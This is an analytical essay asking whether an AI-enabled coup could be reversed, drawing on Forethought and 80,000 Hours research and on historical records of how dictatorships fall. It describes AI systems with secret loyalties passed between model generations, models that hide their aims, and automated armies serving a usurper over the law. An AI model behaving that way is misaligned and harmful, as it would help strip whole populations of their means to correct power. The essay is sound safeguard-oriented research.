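# Would an AI-Enabled Seizure of Power Be Irreversible? The Argument for Safeguards in Advance

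## The argument that a first success would be final

In an AI-enabled seizure of power, one person or a small group illegitimately captures the state, using artificial intelligence (AI) systems to do work that once needed many willing soldiers, police and officials. No such seizure has happened, but some researchers think one is possible within a decade or so, even in an established democracy, and they worry partly because nobody might be able to undo it. A country that lost its courts, press and elections to a ruler with an obedient AI workforce might have no means of getting them back. If so, safeguards have to exist before the first attempt succeeds, whereas democracies mostly repair their defences after something has gone wrong.

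### How democracies correct abuses

The usual method is reactive reform, in which surviving institutions change the rules after an abuse comes to light. A journalist, an auditor or an unhappy colleague exposes an official's abuse. Courts rule against the official, voters or legislators remove him, and the legislature makes the abuse harder to repeat. The Watergate affair in the United States roughly followed this pattern. Newspapers linked a 1972 burglary at the Democratic Party's headquarters to people working for President Nixon's re-election. In July 1974 the Supreme Court ordered Nixon to hand over his tape recordings. He resigned the following month, and in 1978 Congress passed a law providing for special prosecutors to investigate senior officials.

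The method's great merit is that nobody had to foresee Watergate. Reformers wrote the new rule in response to a real case. But each stage relied on an institution that had survived the abuse: a newspaper that could still print, a court whose orders the president still obeyed, and a Congress that could still threaten to remove him. If Nixon could have safely ignored the Court, Congress would probably not have passed the 1978 law.

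A correction channel is any route by which people can remove or reform a bad government. Elections and courts are two examples. Insiders can also stage a coup, crowds can make a country ungovernable, a leader can die and be replaced by someone with other ideas, and foreign states can intervene. Dictatorships close the courts and rig the elections, but these other channels are much harder to shut.

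William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that reactive reform may work poorly with advanced AI. They expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, which would be too fast for institutions that learn by trial and error over human lifetimes. Extra time would help with that problem, but the argument about seizures of power doesn't depend on speed. Even a country that responds quickly could fail to learn from an error that abolished its courts and press.

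### What an AI-enabled seizure would involve

The fullest account is *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, published in April 2025 by Forethought, a research institute concerned with AI strategy. *AI-Enabled Coups* starts from the fact that even dictators depend on other people. Armies need personnel, governments need civil servants and economies need workers, and this spreads power even when the ruler doesn't want it to.

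Ordinary coups show this dependence. Military or other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, sometimes with only a few battalions. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how so few can be enough. Most soldiers want to avoid a bloodbath and end up on the winning side, so the plotters' main task is to convince the rest of the army that they have already won, which is why they rush to the radio station. This rarely works in mature democracies, because soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect their comrades to be loyal too.

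AI could remove this obstacle by changing who or what receives the orders. Davidson and his co-authors distinguish two kinds of loyalty an AI system might have. Loyalty here refers to whose instructions the system follows when instructions conflict, and does not imply any feeling.

AI systems have singular loyalty when they obey one person or small group above the law or the public. This loyalty can be open. In one scenario in the Forethought report, an army facing a dangerous rival buys robots to replace its soldiers, and the head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief. The makers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first, so in some circumstances the robots will carry out an illegal order. According to the report, this would not happen by default, and there would likely be considerable pressure, especially in armies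 and governments, for systems that respect the law. The report's concern is that leaders have strong incentives to push the other way, that it is hard to specify what a machine should do when authorities disagree about what is legal, and that few people will stop to check in a war or other emergency.

A secret loyalty is an AI system's hidden disposition to serve someone other than the people it openly serves. The authors think the most likely beneficiary is an executive at a leading AI company. Suppose the executive has replaced most of the research staff with obedient AI systems. He orders them to build the next generation with a concealed loyalty to him, each generation passes that loyalty to the next, and eventually an army buys the product. The authors acknowledge that this would have been very difficult in 2025. Researchers had shown that a model can hide its aims, but the deception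 was crude, and training a model to do it took so much technical work that colleagues would notice. The authors expect concealment to become easier as AI takes over the research and outside auditors fall behind the company they are auditing.

A few executives or officials with exclusive access to superhuman AI help in weapons design, hacking or political strategy would also have an advantage, even if no AI system in the army were loyal to them.

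Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar separate coups that use military AI, which can follow four pathways, from conventional coups and backsliding aided by AI. A division into three routes is more useful for asking what could be undone afterwards.

One way to seize power is to turn an automated army on the state it serves. A ruler can do this by making the machines loyal to the ruler alone, and a company insider can do it by giving them a secret loyalty. An outsider with far better hacking tools than anyone else could take control of the machines. This would be easier if one company's AI had designed most of the weapons, since they might then share the same flaws. Davidson suggests in the AXRP interview that controlling 10% of the machines could be enough, provided that the other 90% default to doing nothing in a constitutional crisis.

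Another route is to build a new force in secret. Building a private army now takes many people and a long time, so somebody notices. "AI-Enabled Coups", a Forethought paper, argues that a single AI project could one day do more military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade, and that automated factories would have no workers to report what was being built. In the paper's scenario, a company grows so large that the government tries to break it up, and its chief executive responds by having his robots build an army of tiny drones.

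In the remaining route, a sitting head of state uses AI to win elections, enforce the law selectively against opponents and replace officials who might refuse an order, including those in the electoral commission. Davidson's example of this process without AI is Venezuela, which was a healthy democracy for decades but which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. It is hard to say when democracy there ended. This is a problem for reactive reform, which depends on people recognising an abuse, and it also makes it unclear when a "first success" has taken place.

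AI could also assist a traditional coup. If most officers came to rely on one AI adviser, plotters who hacked it could use it to tell them all at once that the army backed the coup. Past plotters have seized radio stations for the same purpose, but hacking the adviser would be more thorough.

All this assumes AI far more capable than anything that existed in 2025. The report concerns systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and cyber offence, and that can run robots able to replace soldiers and manual labourers. It noted that many researchers and industry leaders found such AI plausible by 2030 or 2035. By October 2026 AI had advanced much further in computer work than in the physical work of a soldier, and no army had replaced its troops with machines.

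### The argument in steps

Here, a seizure of power is final if every channel for correcting it is afterwards closed or nearly closed. The argument for believing that a first success would be final, and for acting on that belief, is as follows.

1. The ruler needs no human enforcers (the soldiers, police and officials who carry out orders and can refuse to) and no human workers.
2. Surveillance stops opposition before it forms.
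3. The regime does not change from within.
4. No outside power reverses it.
5. All this holds soon enough after the seizure that nobody removes the ruler in the meantime. So a first success is final.
6. Safeguards can work before a seizure but not after it. So they must come first.

The claim about enforcers and workers matters most to the argument, because there can be no mutiny or palace coup by the guards without human enforcers, and no effective strike without human workers. A ruler who had automated only the army would still be vulnerable to what Davidson describes in Ghana, where a military regime handed back power because too many parts of society would not cooperate. Davidson thinks sufficiently powerful AI could replace the uncooperative parts. In the Forethought report, the ruler replaces even his closest allies, so he no longer owes anybody anything.

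MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to let a government search vast amounts of data to identify dissenters. If this surveillance is good enough, crowds of protesters may never form. That matters more where the ruler still relies on human police, who might hesitate to act against a crowd, than where the police are machines, which a crowd cannot win over.

The argument relies on an earlier work, Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) by Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, for its claims about both the inside of the regime and the world beyond its borders. They define AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that an institution run by such systems could store its goals digitally, copy them without error and check its own machines against the originals, so that neither deaths nor changes of mind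 would alter its course.

Their argument about outsiders applies only to a dominant institution, a regime whose military and economic power no rival inside or outside can contest, so it would not cover someone who seized power in a middling country. Davidson and his co-authors answer this by pointing to the country at the frontier of AI, which they took to be the United States in 2025 and possibly China later. They argue that rapid progress there might give it such an advantage that whoever seized the state could go on to control the rest of the world. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* offers another possibility, that technology might come to favour defence over attack indefinitely. A regime could then hold what it had without dominating its rivals, though it would still have to survive until that happened.

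The argument therefore needs a separate step about timing. A usurper who can seize a capital in a night may need years to automate the power stations, and during those years he depends on people. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue, as a partial answer, that an institution can start without perfect stability, secure itself for a few decades, use that time to secure itself for a few centuries, and so on. Such a regime is self-entrenching, meaning that it uses its power to make its own removal harder. This shortens the period in which the ruler is vulnerable but does not eliminate it, because he still has to survive the first stretch with the means he has when he takes power.

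The last step of the argument is that safeguards must be in place before any seizure of power succeeds. These safeguards may be rules, technical limits or divisions of control. The Forethought report recommends several and says they must be ready by the time AI can meaningfully help a coup. It acknowledges that a determined leader might remove many of them, but argues that he could not change some of them alone, such as the terms on which a company supplies AI to a government. It adds that many potential usurpers are opportunists who would never try without an easy opportunity. The conclusion that safeguards cannot work afterwards follows only if the seizure is final or nearly so, because the bodies that would impose them would then be gone.

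The numbered version is stronger than anything these authors assert. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar write that coup leaders "could potentially stay in power indefinitely", which allows that they might not. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say their claims are mostly about what is feasible, not what is likely. In the interview, Davidson says more casually that once people have seized control, "they just hang onto control", and he finds it easy to tell a story in which this lasts for a very long time. He may be right, but the ease of telling such a story is weak evidence for any of the first five steps.

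### Where the argument comes from, and who doubts it

The idea is older than the concern with AI. The economist Bryan Caplan set out much of it in Caplan (2008), *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter in a book on global catastrophic risks. In a preview for Econlib (2005), he observed that the main totalitarian regimes did not last long and asked whether this was inherent or accidental. He thought their weakness was succession, since milder men took over after Stalin and Mao died. A regime might prevent this by keeping its future leaders away from demoralising outside influences, but as long as freer countries exist, doing so would leave it dangerously behind them. Caplan concluded that the great dangers were any technology that helped to solve the succession problem and any movement towards world government, though he put the chance of a lasting world tyranny at only 5%.

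*AGI and Lock-in* takes up Caplan's explanation and considers how AI would change it. The paper argues that foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, internal rebellion and other things that have brought governments down might each cease to be a threat. It says little about how a tyrant would gain control of an institution this durable, and its central case is one that a large majority of the world's powers agree to set up. The 2025 report describes how a few people could seize power in a functioning state, which makes the problem more urgent. But it has to apply reasoning meant for an institution that already dominates the world to a usurper who has only just taken power.

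Doubters mostly dispute how likely such an outcome is. Stephen Clare's 2024 profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, accepts that AI could help a regime overcome foreign competition, internal resistance and the problem of succession, the last by encoding its ideology in a system that does not die. Clare still thinks it unlikely that a single totalitarian power would come to dominate the globe. The profile puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%, based on what it calls a highly simplified calculation. That estimate is for a regime that lasts for millennia, however, and a seizure of power could be final for everyone alive at the time even if the regime did not last nearly that long.

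According to Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, Anders Sandberg's analysis of dictators' careers suggests that abolishing old age would lengthen the average reign only slightly. A technology that solved the problem of ageing leaders might therefore matter less than Caplan feared. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman know of no credible objection to the idea that an AI-run institution could be perfectly stable, but they admit that they cannot identify and rule out every way its values might drift.

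## What it means for a seizure of power to be irreversible

A seizure of power that people could undo by fighting a civil war is very different from one that nobody could ever undo, though both are naturally called irreversible. Prevention is well worth the effort when a seizure would be very hard to undo, and it is the only chance to stop one that could never be undone. Most cases, real or imagined, lie somewhere in between.

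### Grades of irreversibility

A seizure of power is hard to reverse when people can undo it, but only with much more effort and harm than preventing it would have involved. Almost every successful coup meets this description, so showing that an AI-enabled seizure would be hard to reverse does little to support the claim that the first successful one would be permanent.

A self-entrenching regime keeps making its own removal harder, but it may still be weak enough to fall next week. Self-entrenchment matters because opponents who wait will face a harder task.

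The people ruled cannot reverse a seizure of power when every internal means of correcting it is closed or nearly so. They can't vote the ruler out, strike, rebel or win over his guards, and no faction of insiders can replace him. Foreign states might still bring him down. The seizure is final only if they can't do so either and no successor will change course.

Lock-in is a point after which the range of likely long-run outcomes has shrunk sharply. It need not involve a regime. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, Forethought) gives the examples of human extinction and a future in which independent groups set off to colonise space in different directions, making global coordination permanently infeasible. An irreversible seizure of power also need not cause lock-in, since a tyranny in a small country might be unshakeable and still make little difference to humanity's distant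 future.

A claim that a seizure of power is irreversible is partly a claim about the future, so a regime's long survival can't prove it. Writing about AI catastrophes generally, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a society's failure to recover by some date does not show that its loss is permanent. Anyone who claims permanence has to explain why the realistic routes to recovery would stay closed. For a seizure of power, that means examining each correction channel.

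### The annual removal risk

"Nearly closed" could mean that a channel has a one in a hundred chance of working each year, or one in a million. The annual removal risk, h, is more exact. It is the chance that a regime in place at the start of a year falls during that year, which statisticians call the hazard rate.

If a regime's chance of falling each year, h, stays constant, its chance of surviving t years is (1 − h)^t. When h is small, this is very close to e^(−ht). The regime's expected duration is 1/h years.

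Suppose, with invented figures, that a ruler faces a 2% risk each year from a coup by insiders, 1% from mass protest and 1% from foreign intervention. The regime must survive all three, so the risks add up to a total annual risk, h, of 4%. Its expected duration is 25 years, and its chance of lasting 50 years is exp(−2), or about 14%. Now suppose that robots replace the army and surveillance puts an end to protest. Only the 1% foreign risk remains, so the expected duration rises to 100 years and the chance of lasting 50 years to about 61%. With both internal channels closed, the people it rules can no longer reverse the regime, but it will still probably fall within a couple of centuries.

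The sum is simple, but removing one channel may change the others. A ruler who makes coups impossible may also make protest look hopeless, since crowds often count on soldiers changing sides. Or his new army may frighten neighbouring countries into attacking.

If h stays constant at any level above zero, the regime will eventually fall. To have a real chance of lasting forever, a regime must keep lowering its risk fast enough that the risks of all future years add up to a finite total. In the example, if the remaining 1% halved every ten years, that total would be about 14%, and the regime would have roughly an 87% chance of never falling. So a regime that begins with an ordinary risk of removal could still be permanent if it can keep entrenching itself. It is unclear, however, whether any regime could keep halving the chance of a foreign attack.

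A similar calculation applies to free societies. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that if a society has a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will eventually enter one. Holden Karnofsky argues in *Weak point in “most important century”* that societies that resist becoming fixed keep getting new chances to give in, whereas a few years under a government that wants permanence might be enough to settle things indefinitely. But this reasoning assumes that a permanent state is possible, which is the point in dispute.

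### Irreversible for whom?

A regime with an annual removal risk of about 1.2% has an even chance of lasting sixty years. Someone who was thirty when it began would be ninety by then. For most adults who lived through the seizure, it would be final, because they would never live under another government. But the country and many of their children would outlive the regime.

To have an even chance of lasting a million years, a regime would need an annual risk of removal of about one in 1.4 million, more than 16,000 times smaller than it would need for an even chance of lasting sixty years. Evidence that AI could lower the risk to 1% is therefore almost no help in judging whether it could make a regime last a million years. Doubts that a regime could last a million years are likewise a poor reason to dismiss the possibility of one lasting sixty.

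Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the Forethought report on coups, takes a similar view. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she said she was sceptical of "forever" claims because people lack imagination about how things might change. She didn't think she needed them to justify the worry, since extreme concentration of power would be bad even if it lasted only 100 years, or 10. Even a regime that falls within three years does permanent harm to the people it kills.

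### Competing definitions of lock-in

In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) describes the loss of humanity's potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures". The result might be a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or an unrecoverable dystopia in which civilisation survives in a terrible form. In a passage that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman quote, he says lock-in happens when key aspects of a civilisation's future "are almost impossible to change".

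Whether a country's future is almost impossible to change can depend on whose abilities count. Suppose a dictator's subjects and neighbours are powerless against him, but he could restore free elections tomorrow by signing a decree. He doesn't want to, and nobody expects him to. The country's future is easy to change if his own abilities count, but may be impossible to change if only other people's do.

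Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reject Ord's definition because it requires specifying whose options matter and what those options are. They think this is often hard, for instance with entities created to have a preference against certain changes. If an AI system has the technical means to rewrite a regime's constitution but its makers trained it never to do so, it is unclear whether the system has the option of changing course.

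Lock-in can be defined by probability. A feature of the long-term future becomes locked in at a particular time if there was notable uncertainty beforehand about how it would turn out, and afterwards far fewer outcomes have more than a trivial chance. These are the probabilities that an extremely well-informed observer would give after watching millions of civilisations like ours, while still treating things like the weather as random. For example, a dictator might be able to end his regime in a minute by signing a decree. If the observer was almost certain that he would never sign it and that the regime would outlast him, the outcome would still be locked in.

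This doesn't require settling what the dictator is "able" to do. His possible change of heart is another correction channel, with its own small removal risk. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also allow that an institution can be stable against everything except certain people's decisions, which describes his regime well.

They admit that their definition does not distinguish a rash decision to fix one person's current opinions in place from a society that has reflected for a long time and, while still open to argument, is unlikely to change its mind. A democracy almost certain never to bring back slavery might count as having locked in its abolition, so lock-in in this sense can be good or bad. Ord's approach would also be more useful to someone living under the dictator, because anyone planning resistance needs to know who could still change things.

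Writers also disagree about how long lock-in has to last. For Karnofsky, things such as who is in power must stay in place indefinitely, plausibly for billions of years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman find it useful to call values locked in if they stay so for at least millions of years. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the term more loosely and counts centuries as enough. William MacAskill considers the term hard to define, and in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* he prefers the phrase in the title. It covers effects that could easily not have happened, that can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably change how good the future is. A sixty-year dictatorship would not meet any of these definitions, even if nearly every adult who saw it begin died before it ended.

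### North Korea and Nazi Germany

The Kim family has ruled North Korea since the state was founded in 1948. The regime has survived the deaths of two rulers and a severe famine, and nobody inside the country has managed to remove it. Anyone who was an adult in 1948 would now be at least ninety-six, so for nearly all of those who stayed, the regime lasted the rest of their lives. The people it rules appear unable to reverse its hold on power, though its long survival doesn't prove this by the standard Sienicki and Sienicki propose.

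Foreign powers may be able to remove a regime even when its own people cannot. In October 1950, during the Korean War, American-led forces captured Pyongyang, and the North Korean regime survived because China sent an army to rescue it. Outside powers could try again, but North Korea now has nuclear weapons, so the harm might be enormous.

North Korea's survival suggests a low removal risk, since a regime with a constant 4% annual risk would have had only about a 4% chance of lasting this long. But people single out North Korea because it has lasted, and a few of the past century's many dictatorships would probably have survived for decades by luck alone.

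Nazi Germany closed its internal channels much faster. Within six months of taking office in 1933, Hitler had destroyed the trade unions and banned every other party, and from 1934 soldiers swore an oath to him personally. The insider channel was not quite shut, since a group of officers tried and failed to kill him in July 1944. Someone looking only inside the country in 1938 could reasonably have concluded that the regime would last for generations.

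Allied armies ended Nazi rule after twelve years. The risks from separate ways of losing power add up, so a regime that closes off most of them still faces at least the risk from the most dangerous one left open. Karnofsky thinks outside attack is also the source of change that technology is least likely to remove. If he is right, AI might make many regimes impossible for their own people to remove while leaving most of them open to removal from outside.

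The German case also shows a limit of the removal risk, which measures how likely a regime is to fall but not the harm involved in removing it. Hitler's regime was short-lived, but removing it took a war that killed tens of millions of people. Germany recovered its elections and courts, but the regime's murders of Jews and others could not be undone.

### Power that nobody visibly seized

Both of those regimes have a starting date. Hadshar's 80,000 Hours profile *Extreme power concentration*, first published in 2025, includes an invented scenario in which the takeover has no such date. In 2029, a company called Apex AI automates AI research, and the United States government, afraid of China, puts all American AI development under a council of officials and company executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security, data analysis and AI advisers.

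In one scenario, AI executives gain power without any single step being a coup. By 2032 AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. When the president proposes to block a merger that would give Apex control of 60% of the country's AI computing power, the council's economic models, which run on Apex's technology, forecast economic collapse, and the proposal is quietly dropped. By 2035 the executives are strong enough to take over the council by force, but they don't need to, because the systems that draft and evaluate its decisions already favour them.

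Elections could go on throughout. Hadshar's interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, found it hard to see why a country would give up voting rights that people had spent decades winning. Hadshar didn't expect the United States to abolish the vote either. She imagined small groups within the parties using biased AI systems to pick candidates who suited the technology companies. The candidates would compete to offer better state handouts to jobless voters, while a few oligarchs decided foreign policy and investment and shaped what people believed.

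In this case the removal risk that matters is the risk to the people who made the decisions. Voters might throw out the president every four years without ever disturbing those people, so counting presidents would make the risk look very high. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the same gap when they say that formal authority could persist after effective influence had disappeared. They look instead at whether people can, in practice, still shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI.

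Hadshar's profile distinguishes a power grab from a concentration of power. A group might seize one institution and still be far from making all the important decisions, or it might come to make them all with hardly any seizure. The scenario is therefore a borderline case of an AI-enabled seizure, and, as in Venezuela, nobody could say when the "first success" happened.

In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar doubted that even powerful people could easily tell ordinary corruption and collusion from a change that might make them lose their power permanently. She thought they would fight such a change "tooth and nail" if they recognised it. A cancelled election or tanks in the capital would be an unmistakable sign, but in a gradual case like this one they might never see one.

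## How past seizures of power were undone

Since the Second World War, hundreds of dictators have lost power against their will, nearly all of them in countries without real elections or independent courts. An irreversible AI-enabled seizure of power would break with this record. The record also gives rough figures for how likely an ordinary dictatorship is to be removed in a given year, and AI would have to lower that likelihood to make a seizure irreversible.

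### Who removes dictators

The political scientist Milan Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), counted 316 authoritarian leaders who lost office by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and could establish how 303 of them fell. His count excludes natural deaths, elections, votes by a ruling body and hereditary successions.

| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share |
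|---|---|---|
| Regime insiders removed him | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik calls all 205 removals by insiders coups, whether or not soldiers took part, so the total includes Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. Coups also account for more than half of the roughly 145 irregular exits by leaders between 1945 and 2015 in a data set called Archigos, according to *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a draft study of coups. Another data set, which covers only coups, lists 245 that removed a leader between 1950 and 2024.

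If AI stopped insiders from overthrowing a dictator and left every other risk unchanged, his risk of forced removal would fall by about two thirds, based on Svolik's figures. He could then expect to last roughly three times as long before someone forced him out, but his rule would still not be permanent.

The categories overlap more than the table suggests. Nicolae Ceaușescu of Romania counts among the 32 leaders who fell to uprisings. In December 1989, after riots in Timișoara, he called a rally of about 100,000 people in Bucharest, and the crowd demanded that he resign. He offered higher salaries, then ordered the security forces to clear the square. Protests spread across the country, and the army made his removal possible by refusing to go on using force. Within three days he was under arrest, and after a summary military trial soldiers shot him and his wife.

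Even without AI, some dictators have taken so much power that their allies can no longer credibly threaten to overthrow them. Svolik calls these regimes established autocracies, and those where allies still pose a credible threat contested autocracies. Few rulers become established, because their allies have good reason to stop them early. But the allies can never be sure that a rebellion would succeed, and a dictator who gets away with several small grabs for power may become too strong to challenge. Fidel Castro, for example, ruled Cuba for half a century. Established rulers are rarely removed by their inner circle. A foreign occupier brought down Saddam Hussein, an uprising brought down Muammar Qaddafi, and Stalin died of a stroke.

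A usurper with an obedient automated army would resemble these men from the beginning, so they are better precedents for him than the general whose colleagues depose him after two years. In *The Rise Predicts the Fall*, Sudduth and Bell found that leaders who overthrow an entire regime with a strong and loyal coalition face less danger from most kinds of forced removal. An army of machines loyal only to the usurper would be an extreme case of such a coalition.

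### Leaders fall more often than regimes

A dictatorship often continues after its dictator is gone. After Nicolás Maduro left power in Venezuela, the opposition politician Freddy Guevara warned in a piece for Harvard's Ash Center that Maduro's successors cared more about preserving the regime than about democratic reform.

Geddes, Wright and Frantz, in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014), counted regimes separately from leaders. They define a regime by the formal and informal rules that determine which group its leaders come from. Iran has had two since 1925, the monarchy of the shahs and the clerical state that replaced it in 1979. By this definition they found 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 in countries of more than a million people. The average dictator lasted about seven years before someone ousted him, and the average regime lasted about twice as long.

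The median regime lasted 14 years. The median was eight for military regimes, in which officers rule together and can restrain their leader, and for personalist regimes, in which one man controls policy and appointments. Regimes run by ruling parties or royal families generally lasted longer. Each year, a military regime had about a 13% chance of falling and a monarchy about a 2% chance. At those rates, a military regime would have an even chance of lasting five years, and a monarchy 34. Someone who seized power and began with a military regime's yearly risk of falling would have to cut that risk to less than a tenth to have an even chance of ruling for sixty years.

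Regaining courts and elections has usually taken longer than these figures suggest, because another autocracy followed more than half of the breakdowns. Fewer than a quarter of leader changes brought democracy. Geddes and colleagues also measured how long countries went before crossing a common threshold for democracy. The median was 28 years, twice as long as the median regime lasted.

Fewer than one in five regimes brought down by force, such as a coup, uprising or invasion, were followed by democracy, compared with nearly three quarters of those that ended through an election or a change of rules by insiders. Geddes and colleagues warn that they did not control for other causes, so this does not show that peaceful endings produce democracy. The pattern does fit rulers' incentives, however. After losing power, 69% of personalist rulers were exiled, imprisoned or killed, compared with 37%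 of the leaders of ruling parties. Personalist rulers therefore have little to gain from negotiating, and force played a part in more than 80% of their regimes' collapses. An AI-enabled seizure by one person would almost by definition produce a personalist regime.

### Greece, 1967 to 1974

In the spring of 1967, Greece's king was in a long dispute with George Papandreou, a former prime minister. A group of colonels took power on 21 April, shortly before a May election that the left was expected to win. They sent tanks into Athens, arrested politicians in their homes, and closed the ordinary means of correction by censoring the press and banning political parties. In December the king tried to organise a counter-coup, but it failed within a day and he fled to Rome.

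Greece's military dictator, Georgios Papadopoulos, tried to loosen his rule in 1973 by appointing a civilian prime minister and promising elections. That November, students occupied the Athens Polytechnic, and the army drove a tank through its gates. More than twenty people died in the crackdown. A week later Dimitrios Ioannidis, the head of the military police, overthrew Papadopoulos and stopped the reforms. Insiders had removed a dictator, but they put a harsher one in his place.

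In July 1974 Dimitrios Ioannidis, who led Greece's military junta, backed a coup in Cyprus, aiming to unite the island with Greece. Turkey invaded Cyprus five days later. Greece's mobilisation was chaotic, and the country faced a war with a stronger neighbour that was also its NATO ally. On 23 July the senior commanders decided to return power to civilians, and Konstantinos Karamanlis, a former prime minister, flew home from Paris to form a government. Elections followed in November, and in 1975 a court convicted the leaders of the 1967 coup of treason. Goemans and Marinov, in *Electoral Reversals* (2011), attribute the junta's fall to its botched intervention in Cyprus and the threat of war with Turkey.

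### Argentina, 1976 to 1983

In March 1976 the commanders of Argentina's armed forces removed President Isabel Perón, dissolved Congress, replaced the Supreme Court and suspended political parties. Their security forces abducted and murdered people they considered subversive. An official commission later documented nearly 9,000 disappearances, and human rights groups put the total as high as 30,000. From 1977 the mothers of some of the disappeared marched in the main square of Buenos Aires, and the regime abducted and killed several of them. The marches kept opposition visible but did not bring down the regime.

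By early 1982 Argentina's economy was in crisis. On 30 March the trade unions held a large protest against the military government in Buenos Aires's main square. Three days later the junta's third president, General Leopoldo Galtieri, sent troops to occupy the Falkland Islands, which Britain governed and Argentina claimed, and cheering crowds filled the same square. Britain retook the islands in June, and the army removed Galtieri within days. His successor let political parties operate again and called elections, while the generals passed an amnesty law to protect themselves. Raúl Alfonsín won the presidency in October 1983. The new Congress annulled the amnesty, and in 1985 a court convicted five of the former commanders.

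The Greek and Argentine juntas each lasted between seven and eight years, close to the median for regimes of their type. Neither country had a free press or an independent court that could have corrected the regime. Turkey and Britain defeated them without advancing on Athens or Buenos Aires, but defeat convinced senior officers that the regime was harming the armed forces and the country. The officers could act on that conclusion because soldiers took orders from them. If the army had answered only to Ioannidis or Galtieri, either man might have lost his war and kept his office, as Saddam Hussein did for twelve years after his defeat in Kuwait in 1991.

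### When plotters hold elections

Goemans and Marinov compare Greece with Mali, where soldiers overthrew Moussa Traoré in 1991 after his government had fired on protesters. The Malian officers gave up power through competitive elections. Goemans and Marinov studied more than 200 coups between 1960 and 2001 to find out which outcome was more common. Before the end of the Cold War, most successful plotters kept power for themselves. After 1990, 74% of coups were followed by competitive elections within five years. In *Coups and Democracy*, the 2014 journal version, they move the dividing line to 1991 and again find that elections followed a majority of later coups.

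*A coup for democracy?* (Goemans 2014) attributes elections after coups to pressure from foreign donors. The end of the Soviet Union removed a major source of aid to poor countries, just as the European Union and later the United States began withholding aid from new regimes that did not hold elections. Countries that depended most on Western aid held elections soonest, a pattern that did not exist before 1990. In Niger, General Salou Djibo held elections after his 2010 coup, but first secured immunity for himself and his fellow plotters.

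The 74% also partly reflects a change in who attempted coups. Plotters have less reason to attempt one if they expect to have to hold an election and expect voters to choose policies they dislike. Coups became rarer, and Goemans argues that those that still took place came disproportionately from plotters whose policy preferences were closer to ordinary voters' than the government's were.

This is probably the most encouraging figure in the record, but it has little bearing on a seizure in the United States or China, which don't need foreign aid. It may not hold for poor countries today either, since the data end in 2001. In 2020 Mali's army took power again, and this time it repeatedly postponed the elections it had promised.

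### How often mass protest succeeds

The best-known figures on protest come from Erica Chenoweth, a political scientist at Harvard. They cover campaigns with "maximalist" aims, such as overthrowing a government or winning independence. In an Epicenter interview, *The Lasting Power of Nonviolent Resistance*, Chenoweth said that about half of nonviolent campaigns had succeeded over the century or so that the original data covered. The rate fell to 33% in the most recent eight years of data, which ran to 2017. A later summary in Peace Magazine's *Newsworthy* gives success rates since 2010 of under 34% for nonviolent revolutions and 8% for violent ones.

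Chenoweth's essay *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) attributes the decline in the success of nonviolent campaigns both to cleverer responses by governments and to changes in the movements themselves. Greater brutality does not seem to be the main cause, since Peace Science Digest reports that mass killings of nonviolent campaigners became less frequent during the decline. Governments did use some lethal violence against 92% of nonviolent campaigns after 2007, up from 80% between 1900 and 2006. Chenoweth explains success mostly by size. Peaceful movements attract more people, and police and soldiers, being human, are less willing to shoot unarmed crowds.

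Other figures are bleaker. The Ash Center's Nonviolent Action Lab, where Chenoweth works, reports that about 90% of mass movements demanding democracy have failed since 2010. That figure covers a narrower set of movements than the one-third success rate, which may explain some, though perhaps not all, of the gap. Crabtree and Holbein (2026) reanalysed the data in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* and found no clear basis for the claim that nonviolent campaigns do much better than violent ones. They don't claim that nonviolence backfires.

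These percentages are the chance that a campaign succeeds once it exists. They exclude every year in which a dictator faced no campaign, so they are not annual risks of removal. A regime that stopped movements from forming could therefore become much safer from removal without changing the success rate of those that did form.

### How far the record carries over

The Greek colonels, the Argentine generals and Ceaușescu had all silenced the press, subdued the courts and ended real elections, and all of them fell. Losing those three institutions therefore does not make a seizure of power irreversible. The case that an AI-enabled seizure would be irreversible has to rest on AI removing the means of reversal that remained in Greece, Argentina and Romania, above all the army's ability to stop obeying.

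Even so, the record is not very comforting. 80,000 Hours observes that no oppressive regime has lasted in unchanging form for more than about a century, but a century is longer than most lives. Communist rule in Russia lasted 74 years, and North Korea is on its third generation of Kims. A short reign can also do immense damage. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's people in four years.

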